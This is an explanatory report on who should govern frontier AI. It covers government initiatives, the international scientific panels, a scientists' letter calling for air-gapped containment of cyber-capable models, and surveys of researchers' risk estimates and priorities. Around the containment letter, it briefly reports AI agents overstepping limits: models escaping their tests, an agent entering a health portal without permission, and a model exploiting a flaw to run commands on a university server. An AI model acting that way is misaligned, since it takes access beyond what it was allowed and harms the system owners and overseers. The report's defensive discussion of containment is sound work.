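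The leaders asked companies to adopt open safety procedures, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise. They also asked members of the United Nations to explore a new international institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

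Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). However, IAEA inspectors rely on agreements that bind the states they inspect, and the September statement is not binding. It also neither specifies the thresholds nor creates the proposed agency, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, lists the large AI powers that had not signed: the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. Since most frontier companies are American or Chinese, the signatories were asking for mandatory tests of companies that mostly answer to other governments.

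The European Commission is the main exception, because companies that sell general-purpose models in the European Union must already comply with its AI Act. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch argued that the EU and the United States should start by enforcing the AI Act and existing laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions. He objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He thinks politicians are losing control of the companies and mistake this for losing control of the technology.

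### Burnham's Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, preferred working through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes four guardrails. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers must tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape the technology's future.

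The September statement also includes incident reports and independent checks, so the two proposals differ more in membership than in content. The best argument for Burnham's route is that the G20 includes all six of the powers Stanciuc lists as missing. The G20's record is less encouraging. Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, reviewed 71 official G20 documents and found that members had kept up cooperative language on AI through a pandemic and a war. But the AI principles they adopted in 2019 were non-binding, and members can more easily keep up cooperative language when it doesn't commit them to anything.

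The timetable is a more immediate problem. The Manchester summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. By then, the period covered by Amodei's September warning will be over. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long and asked the AI Security Institute to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

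France launched its own text, the Paris Call, on 9 November. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, but that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked means of enforcement. Governments had started three separate initiatives in ten weeks. In September, ChannelNews suggested in *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) that countries that had not signed the Finnish and Norwegian text might simply have wanted to lead one themselves.

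### Slow, political and open to lobbying

Governments have often made rules long after the harm occurred. The Los Angeles Times column that quotes Altman favours regulation and gives several American examples. Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934, five years after the stock market crash. Doctors had identified black lung in coal miners by the middle of the nineteenth century, but the federal government did not begin overseeing coal dust until 1969. Rules delayed that long would be useless against a danger that might arrive within a year or two.

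The former OECD official who criticised the Security Council session writes in IPS Journal that governments can move quickly when they want to. They set up the International Energy Agency soon after the oil shock of the 1970s, and in 1989 they created a task force against money laundering. The official also cites the 15% minimum tax for large companies that countries agreed through the OECD in 2021, but the United States withdrew as soon as Trump returned to office. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may be politically possible only once the costs of inaction are too great to ignore. After the Hugging Face break-in, 21 countries issued a statement within about two months, but no treaty followed.

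Elections and diplomacy can also change what a public body works on, without any company having to dispute a scientific finding. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how quickly this happened in 2025. In February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias, which it had promised in 2023 to study. Months later, the United States renamed its own institute and told it to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. G7 leaders then issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety".

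One government can interfere with another's institute. For a time in 2026, the Trump administration stopped American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety tests. It lifted the block on 11 October, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The British institute had public money and a mandate from ministers, but these did not give it access to models that the US government wanted to withhold.

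Kraus's best example of capture is from France. France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in asking for voluntary self-regulation. In between, Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, was a former digital minister who had helped found President Macron's party, and he warned that the Act could "kill Mistral". Macron had favoured start-ups for years, so lobbying may not have been decisive. The EU also kept rules for general-purpose models in the final Act, so this was at most a failed attempt at capture.

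Khan accepts much of this criticism. She says that political money has distorted Congress, that judges regularly veto economic protections, and that the executive has stopped enforcing the law against wealthy interests. She still thinks handing regulation to the companies is clearly a mistake. Her position is coherent if voters can repair the institutions in time. That is harder to believe on Amodei's timetable than on the timetable for railways or nuclear power.

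### How the two scientific panels work

Scientists can assess a danger without first deciding what to do about it, and governments have set up two international panels to make such assessments. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which has appeared in full twice, in January 2025 and February 2026. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. The Assembly appointed its 40 members the following February.

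| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Britain chose Yoshua Bengio as chair; about 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated an advisory panel | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them for three years |
| Who pays | Mainly the British government, which provides the secretariat | The UN, whose Secretariat supports the panel |
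| Who writes | Independent researchers under the chair, with comments from the advisers | The members, who serve as individuals |
| Who may veto | No government; the chair and writers control the text | No single government, though the Assembly as a whole votes on members |

Neither panel tells governments which policies to adopt. The Safety Report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the known safeguards work. The UN panel's yearly report must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. No more than two of the UN panel's members may share a nationality or an affiliation, so that no one country or employer dominates.

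People often compare the UN panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* does. The IPCC gives governments much more control. Their delegates must agree on its summary for policymakers line by line, so a single country can hold up a sentence. This is slow and tends to make the language cautious, but a government that has approved a summary cannot easily dismiss it later. The AI panels can write faster and more freely, but governments can ignore them more easily. The United States voted against appointing the UN panel.

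The two panels are also not fully independent of politics or of each other. Governments nominate or approve many of the people involved, and Britain could stop paying for the Safety Report. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and he has campaigned for particular rules under his own name. His scientific standing is not in doubt, but someone who distrusts his judgement about catastrophic risk will not find the UN panel a fully independent check on the Safety Report.

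### The letter from 400 scientists

Scientists also act outside official panels. On 13 October 2026, researchers in AI and computer security published an open letter about models that had escaped from their tests. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* counted 463 signatories from 34 countries, and nearly 500 people had signed by 24 October. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the AI textbook author Stuart Russell and the cryptographer Ron Rivest. David Lie of the University of Toronto said in BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that he and his colleagues drafted the letter after talking to people in both fields.

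The signatories asked every organisation that develops, deploys or tests models capable of cyberattacks to adopt much stronger containment immediately. Such models should be "air-gapped" by default, meaning cut off from all outside networks. The scientists also asked for an international body, set up in consultation with governments and experts, to standardise safer ways of giving models outside access, such as an internet connection. Developers would have to report containment failures to this body, which would keep a registry of the incidents and eventually make them public.

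The registry would be useful because each company mostly sees its own accidents. In June an OpenAI agent entered an Australian health statistics portal without permission, and in a separate test Anthropic's Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a university's server, according to Infobae's *Más de 400 científicos acusaron a los laboratorios de IA de negligencia* (2026). If several laboratories had made the same mistake in building their test environments, each might treat its own case as isolated, but someone with all the reports could see the pattern.

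Yann LeCun, who did not sign the letter, has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and provide little evidence about existential risk. The signatories partly agree with him. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes their description of some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that better procedures could have prevented. A person can therefore think extinction very unlikely and still support everything in the letter, which is probably why it attracted both security specialists and people known for warning about catastrophe.

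The signatories still ask for things that scientists cannot provide. Scientists can design a secure test environment, but they cannot make a company use it or report that it failed. The signatories consider voluntary commitments insufficient, and NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* notes that no US federal law specifically governs these models. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had recently suggested an international "technology stability board" with similar duties, which other governments would need to join.

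### What scientists cannot decide

Suppose a panel finds that three more months of testing would cut the chance of a serious cyberattack from 4% to 2% but delay a medical tool that saves 1,000 lives a month. The panel can estimate both effects and explain how uncertain it is, but it has no special authority to say whether halving the risk is worth 3,000 lives. That depends partly on the factual question of how bad the attack would be, and partly on a value judgment about how much certain deaths should count against possible ones.

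In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI and have them in operation by the end of 2026. They did not say what the lines should be, which made it easier to collect signatures but left the hardest decision to governments. In early December 2026, Burnham was still asking for a first agreement on principles.

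Independence is also scarce among scientists. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that private owners hold almost 80% of the world's AI computing power. Researchers who stay at universities often depend on companies for computing, and many take industry money. A panel that excluded everyone with such ties would lose many of the people who know the newest models best.

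### Dividing the work

Many people in the dispute want to combine leadership by governments and independent scientists. Scientists would assess the risks, governments would decide what to do about them, and companies would give both the access they need. This would give each group the work it is best placed to do and prevent any of them from settling the matter alone.

The AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham in November shows how this can work. Its staff wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. They also thought AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but said they "remain highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham turned this into a warning that the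 world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", and proposed his compact. He was entitled to act on uncertain advice, and because the institute published its letter, anyone could see that he was more certain than its staff.

But the institute answers to ministers, and a future government might not publish a letter it disliked. The former OECD official wants an international body with an independent technical staff, and suggests copying the OECD's convention against bribery. Under that convention, experts assess each country and the members approve the assessment by "consensus minus one", so in practice the country under review cannot block a critical report by itself. Under the same rule for AI, the United States would need the support of at least one other member to block a critical assessment of American developers.

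American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and their engineers inspect one another's plants. In the Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), an expert on the institute's advisory board distinguishes learning about new risks, which the institute does well, from imposing binding rules and penalties. Industry can lead the learning because it has the best engineers. But companies regulate themselves partly because they fear something harsher from the government, and the expert worries that the American government can no longer make that threat credibly.

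The combined arrangement is weakest on testers' access to models. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, and Burnham could only ask the companies to be transparent and offer them his institute's help. A developer that expects a bad assessment can delay the testers, turn them away, or limit what they see, as OpenAI did with METR. Only governments can create the legal right of access that would fix this.

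## Do these bodies represent the views of most AI researchers?

Each side in this dispute claims the support of AI researchers. A proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people intended) poses a significant threat of catastrophe. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues complain that a few powerful voices dominate a public debate full of extreme promises and threats. Both rely on surveys of researchers.

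A researcher can give AI a 10% chance of killing everyone, worry more from day to day about misinformation, and want a scientific association to lead the discussion instead of Anthropic or a billionaire's foundation. An industry-run body or donor-funded think tank may therefore represent researchers only in part, sharing most researchers' estimate of the risk but not their priorities or their view of who should lead.

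### Who answered the surveys

Most of the evidence comes from four surveys. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) asked machine-learning researchers which institutions they trusted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) asked for forecasts, including the probability of human extinction. AI Impacts, the Californian group behind that survey, repeated it in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, asked researchers about their hopes and worries.

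| Survey | When | Whom the team invited | Answers analysed | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | Authors at two leading machine-learning conferences | 524 | 17% |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Authors at five leading conferences and one journal | 2,778 | 15% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI papers in a large online archive | 4,260 | 4.3% |
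| AI Impacts, fourth round | December 2024 | Authors in the same six venues as in 2023 | 1,580 | 10% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which includes everyone who started the questionnaire. The table gives 4.3% because it includes only the people whose answers they analysed.

None of the four surveys covers the whole field. Conference authors include few engineers who build products. The archive that O'Donovan and colleagues used also holds work by scientists who apply AI in other subjects and by social scientists who study it. Of their respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample has too few people from frontier companies, because those companies now publish less in the six venues. All four predate the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, so they may understate how worried researchers are now.

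### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked respondents for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They randomly gave each respondent one of three slightly different versions of the question. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version.

In the 2024 round, the median for the general version rose from 5% to 10%. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because some respondents gave very large numbers. Portfolio reports that across all three versions, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more and 26% put it at 25% or more. The rise from 2023 may reflect a real change of opinion, but the response rate also fell by a third, so a different mix of people may have answered.

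Many of the people who give these figures are optimists. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Luye Bao and colleagues found a similar mixture in a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

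The best-known people warning about catastrophe are more worried than the typical respondent, though not by as much as critics suggest. Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. In the 2024 survey, the median answer was 10%, and only about a quarter of respondents answered 25% or more. Yoshua Bengio said 20% in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, replying to Jacob Coxon's resignation that month, gave more than 10% over the same period, according to Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The general survey question had no deadline, so Hinton's and Hubinger's ten-year estimates are further above the median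 than they look.

Other prominent researchers disagree with them, including Yann LeCun, who blames the recent break-ins mainly on poor engineering. In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a position between the two camps in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think how fast it affects society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence, and want institutional reform and more effort to make society resilient.

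In the 2024 survey, a quarter of respondents put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter at 25% or more. Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field "can't agree on anything" and that a layperson cannot treat the median as an expert consensus. A reader commented on his article that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction would call for very similar policies. This argument is persuasive for precautions with few drawbacks, but a long halt to development would delay whatever benefits AI brings, and the difference between 1% and 25% could easily determine whether it is justified.

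People who study AI risk for a living express more concern. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. Under current trends, the experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). With reasonable, cost-effective precautions, the number fell to five.

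Those results are not comparable with the surveys of conference authors. Saeri and colleagues counted as a catastrophe any event with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a severe cyberattack could cause losses that large without threatening humanity's survival. People who think AI is dangerous are also more likely to become specialists in its dangers. The study is therefore good evidence about specialists in AI risk, but it can't show what most AI researchers think.

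### What a low response rate can hide

Suppose a survey team writes to 1,000 researchers and 150 reply, of whom 60, or 40%, consider extinction a serious risk. The true share among the 1,000 could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 850 agree, to 91%, if all of them do. Inviting 20,000 people instead of 1,000 would not narrow this range unless a larger proportion replied.

The problem is worse for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, whose finding is popular with critics of the catastrophe agenda. About 3.4% of the researchers who answered its open question named existential risk as their main worry. The same arithmetic puts the share among everyone invited between 0.1% and 96%.

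The extremes are implausible because they would require the people who replied to be completely unlike those who didn't. To narrow the range, a survey team has to show that opinions about risk had little to do with who replied. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, gives evidence for this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Her team paid respondents $50 each and sent many reminders, which should have brought in people with little interest in the subject. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the last page, so few people can have quit because the questions about extinction irritated them.

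Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Fear of extinction is unlikely to be why they spent 15 minutes on a survey, yet their median estimate was 5%, the same as the whole sample's. Only about 10% of respondents were particularly interested in the subject.

Grace also compared respondents with non-respondents. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often than average but gave higher estimates of the risk. These two biases shift the estimates in different directions, and neither seems large enough to change the main result.

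In a forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated the effect of a moderate response bias. If researchers worried about risk were three times as likely to reply as the others, a reported 40% would really be about 20%. For example, if 180 of 1,000 researchers are worried, and 30% of them reply but only 10% of the rest do, the team receives 54 worried answers and 82 others, so the worried make up about 40% of the sample.

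The same correction would reduce the 51% who in 2024 put the risk at 10% or more to about 26%. Grace's evidence suggests that a threefold difference is too large, though most of that evidence comes from the 2023 round, when more people replied. It is therefore uncertain whether a majority of researchers put the risk at 10% or more. It is much more certain that a substantial minority do, since that would be true even with Christiano's correction.

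The questions may also have influenced the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey had an alarmist bias. O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as forecasters at all, and point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Small changes in wording did affect other answers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how many years it would take for human-level AI to become 50% likely, and the combined answer was 17 years. They asked others how likely it was by particular dates, and those answers implied 34 years.

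The extinction estimates changed less between versions, but respondents were asked for a number in every version. Someone who has barely considered the question may write 5% to mean "very unlikely". However, a quarter of respondents in 2024 gave 1% or less, so many were willing to write smaller numbers when they meant them. Grace and colleagues say that experts in AI are not necessarily good at forecasting. Their figures are better evidence that many researchers do not rule out disaster than of how likely disaster is.

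### What researchers worry about most

O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 open-ended answers into categories by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, at 3.4%, was outside the top ten.

The team's own publicity overstated this result. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title with "Our survey suggests not". But the question allowed people only one main worry, so those who named something else could still have been concerned about an existential threat.

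The 3.4% also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues divided the answers. They used separate categories for existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together these come to 12%, or slightly less because some answers fell into more than one category, which would be larger than any single category in the list. It would be just as fair to combine malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, which appeared in nearly a quarter of answers. Loss of control over AI is therefore a more common main worry than the 3.4% suggests, but still much less common than worry about what people will do with AI.

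AI Impacts found much the same order with a different method. In 2024 it described various scenarios for the next 30 years and asked how much concern each deserved. This is how many respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern, according to Portfolio:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes false information, such as deepfakes, easier to spread | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
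| Dangerous groups obtain powerful tools such as engineered viruses; authoritarian control of populations; growing inequality | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI system with badly set goals | 46% |

Both surveys found that researchers worry most about people using AI to deceive or harm others. This agreement is more informative than either result alone because the two teams began with opposite suspicions about the public debate. Nearly half of the respondents to the AI Impacts question also thought that a powerful system with the wrong goals deserved serious concern, a view that the open question did not reveal.

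Most researchers surveyed want AI safety research to have a higher priority. The share was 72% in 2024. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues found 68%, compared with 47% in a 2016 survey that defined safety differently. The 2019 definition included making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. A researcher who wants driverless cars to stop for pedestrians could support such research without any interest in extinction risk, so the Center for AI Safety and its critics could both cite the 68%.

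Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to rate the importance of particular problems, and the top five were bias in criminal justice, the safety of autonomous vehicles, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance. Those answers date from 2019, before chatbots were in general use, but O'Donovan and colleagues still recorded worries about privacy and bias five years later. Anthropic's proposed testing list nevertheless omits both, and the British government's institute no longer focuses on bias.

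Anthropic's list matches researchers' concerns better on cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are forms of malicious use. It may also match newer opinion on automated AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Those from universities were more sceptical about explosive growth than those from frontier companies. Twenty-five interviews cannot establish what most researchers think, but they suggest that a body staffed mainly from frontier companies would give this risk more weight than a body of academics.

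### Whether researchers want AI development to slow down

Amodei, the AI Futures Project and many of the donor-funded groups want frontier development to slow down. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace would make them most optimistic over the next five years, and neither a slowdown nor a speed-up had majority support. 34% preferred a faster pace than the current one, 34% a slower one, and 29% no change. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9% in a year.

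More recent evidence suggests that researchers favour caution, but it is limited. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 authors of AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and that nearly 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes what appears to be the same survey and reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development. If it is the same survey, more than a tenth wanted development to stop.

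Even if the 103 had been a random sample, the 40% would have a margin of error of more than nine percentage points in either direction. Cybernews also asked a different question from AI Impacts, so the two results don't measure a trend. The survey does suggest that many researchers fear self-improving AI. About 30% thought it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

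A smaller survey of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, also suggests that researchers are cautious about the companies' goals. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% of its 475 respondents preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) directly. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. This preference is not support for a pause, since a developer could share it and work just as quickly.

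In the same 2025 survey, 76% thought that simply scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Opinion may have changed since. In the Cybernews survey, 22% said AGI already existed, although 52% thought that reaching it needed a fundamental breakthrough. Some respondents must have been using different definitions of AGI.

### Whom researchers would put in charge

Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how much they would trust various organisations to act in the public's interest if those organisations could strongly shape advanced AI. The scale ran from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations outside government and intergovernmental research organisations both scored above 2. The European Union scored 1.98, the Partnership on AI 1.89 and the United Nations 1.74.

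Researchers placed moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft more than Facebook. They gave low scores to state bodies such as the American and Chinese governments, and researchers working in the United States gave the American military 0.73. In a 2018 survey, the American public gave its military 1.56 and the United Nations 1.06, so the American public and AI researchers might choose very different people to supervise AI.

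These scores favour the scientists' case over the case for national governments, and don't fit the case for industry particularly well. But they are seven years old. In 2019 OpenAI had only just changed from a nonprofit into a company with capped profits, Anthropic did not exist, and neither international scientific panel had been set up. Respondents also rated the Partnership on AI a year before Access Now resigned from it. Trusting an organisation is also not quite the same as wanting it to lead, since someone might trust a scientific society completely and still think that only a government can fine a company.

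Later surveys found more direct evidence of discontent with industry. Most of the researchers who answered O'Donovan and colleagues' survey agreed that the technology industry has too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Two-thirds thought that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. A Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, found that experts and the public both wanted more regulation.

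Most respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey also wanted advanced models to be open source, which puts them closer to Hugging Face's Clément Delangue than to people who want to restrict access to dangerous models. However, the team did not define "open source". In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, only 22% of researchers said that authors must always share a trained model, and 59% agreed that institutions should review work for possible harm before publishing it.

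The 272 specialists in the Delphi study assigned the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", which include regulators, government leaders and standards bodies, GlobeNewswire reports. Responsibility for reducing a risk is different from authority to set the rules. A chemical company is responsible for its waste, for example, but few people think it should decide how much waste is legal. Companies could cite the study to support an industry-run body, but it would not be enough to justify one.

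Researchers generally want less industry control, but they do not agree on a particular arrangement. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, who disagreed about how to govern automated AI research, and some thought that certain remedies could be worse than the problem. The interviewees' most common concerns were the concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view. A private authority run by three companies would do little to reduce either concern unless it published its findings.

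Donor-funded think tanks are largely missing from this evidence. Zhang and colleagues focused on companies, governments, and scientific and international organisations. Two of the survey teams have links to these donors. Open Philanthropy and a US defence research programme helped fund the research by Zhang and colleagues, whose respondents still rated the military badly. Grace says that money for surveys like hers has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please a funder.

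### What open letters can show

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

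The statement made it hard to claim that only outsiders and science fiction enthusiasts feared extinction. But its signatures show only a minimum number of supporters, not the share of researchers who agree. People who didn't sign may disagree, or they may never have seen the statement, dislike its organiser or fear their employer's reaction. The statement also named no policy, so supporters of licensing, a pause or more research could all sign it. In a poll two months later, 70% of American voters agreed with the same wording, and in 2024 about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did.

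The proposed treaty therefore overstates its case when it uses the 2023 statement as evidence of a broad consensus. It also cites the finding that 38% of conference authors gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, but the other 62% gave a lower figure. There is a consensus only in the weaker sense that most researchers think the danger is worth studying.

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July 2026, all from people at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The number had passed 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and was 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

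They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan describes this as a request for the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. That is more accurate than the headline of CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which makes it sound like a demand to slow down at once. OpenAI's response, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, also placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". An employee could therefore have signed while opposing any slowdown in 2026.

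The share of company researchers who agree is unknown, because it depends on whom one counts. The 1,324 signatories would be 13% of the employees who could have signed if there were 10,000 of them, but under 3% if there were 50,000. Senior executives also signed, which makes the other signatures harder to interpret. A junior researcher at Anthropic took little risk by signing a letter that the chief executive had signed, and may have felt some pressure to sign it.

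Encode AI, a donor-funded nonprofit, helped to organise the letter, so the letter is good evidence that such groups and many frontier company employees share a concern about automated AI research. It provides no evidence about the views of the university researchers who make up most of the survey samples.

Adding up signatures across letters would not show what most researchers think, because people such as Bengio sign several. Nearly 500 scientists called for stricter containment in October 2026, but that figure is a minimum, and many of them were specialists in computer security. People also sign letters for other causes. Willison describes one from earlier in July that defended the tradition of building on existing technology, and Anthropic notably did not sign it.

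### How far the bodies can claim to speak for researchers

Most researchers who answered these surveys gave catastrophe a probability too high to ignore, and the bodies that warn about it can fairly say so. But the surveys don't show that most researchers share Hinton's or Hubinger's estimate for the next decade, because the main question had no deadline. If AI Impacts repeated its survey now, after the break-in, it might well find more concern, but that is only a prediction.

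These bodies' claim to represent researchers is weakest on priorities. A think tank that works only on extinction risk represents a minority of researchers, although most of the others would probably be glad that somebody does the work. A body that covered cyberattacks, misinformation and surveillance as well as loss of control would come closer to what researchers say they want.

The Frontier Model Forum and the planned standards authority have the weakest case for leading the discussion, since most of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed already thought industry had too much influence over research. This doesn't show that researchers want governments to lead, either. In the only detailed ratings, from 2019, researchers trusted scientific associations more than the governments of the two countries where most frontier companies are based.

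## Does funding change what is studied and recommended?

Researchers who think industry has too much say over AI research could be worried about influence, where a funder changes what a researcher thinks, or selection, where a funder pays for more work by a researcher who already holds the view it favours. Both can shift the public agenda, because the favoured view ends up with more papers, more staff and more people free to testify. But only influence corrupts anyone's judgement, so in a case of selection a scientist can truthfully say that the money did not change their views, even while it changes the field.

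Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, trace a medical disaster to drug companies' choice of which researchers to fund. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard judged the drugs by whether patients survived, which took years to find out. Joel Morganroth and R. A. Winkle measured whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the quicker method and made no effort to convert its critics. When Winkle noticed possible deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept using the same method, and it became the default even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By then the drugs had killed tens of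 thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

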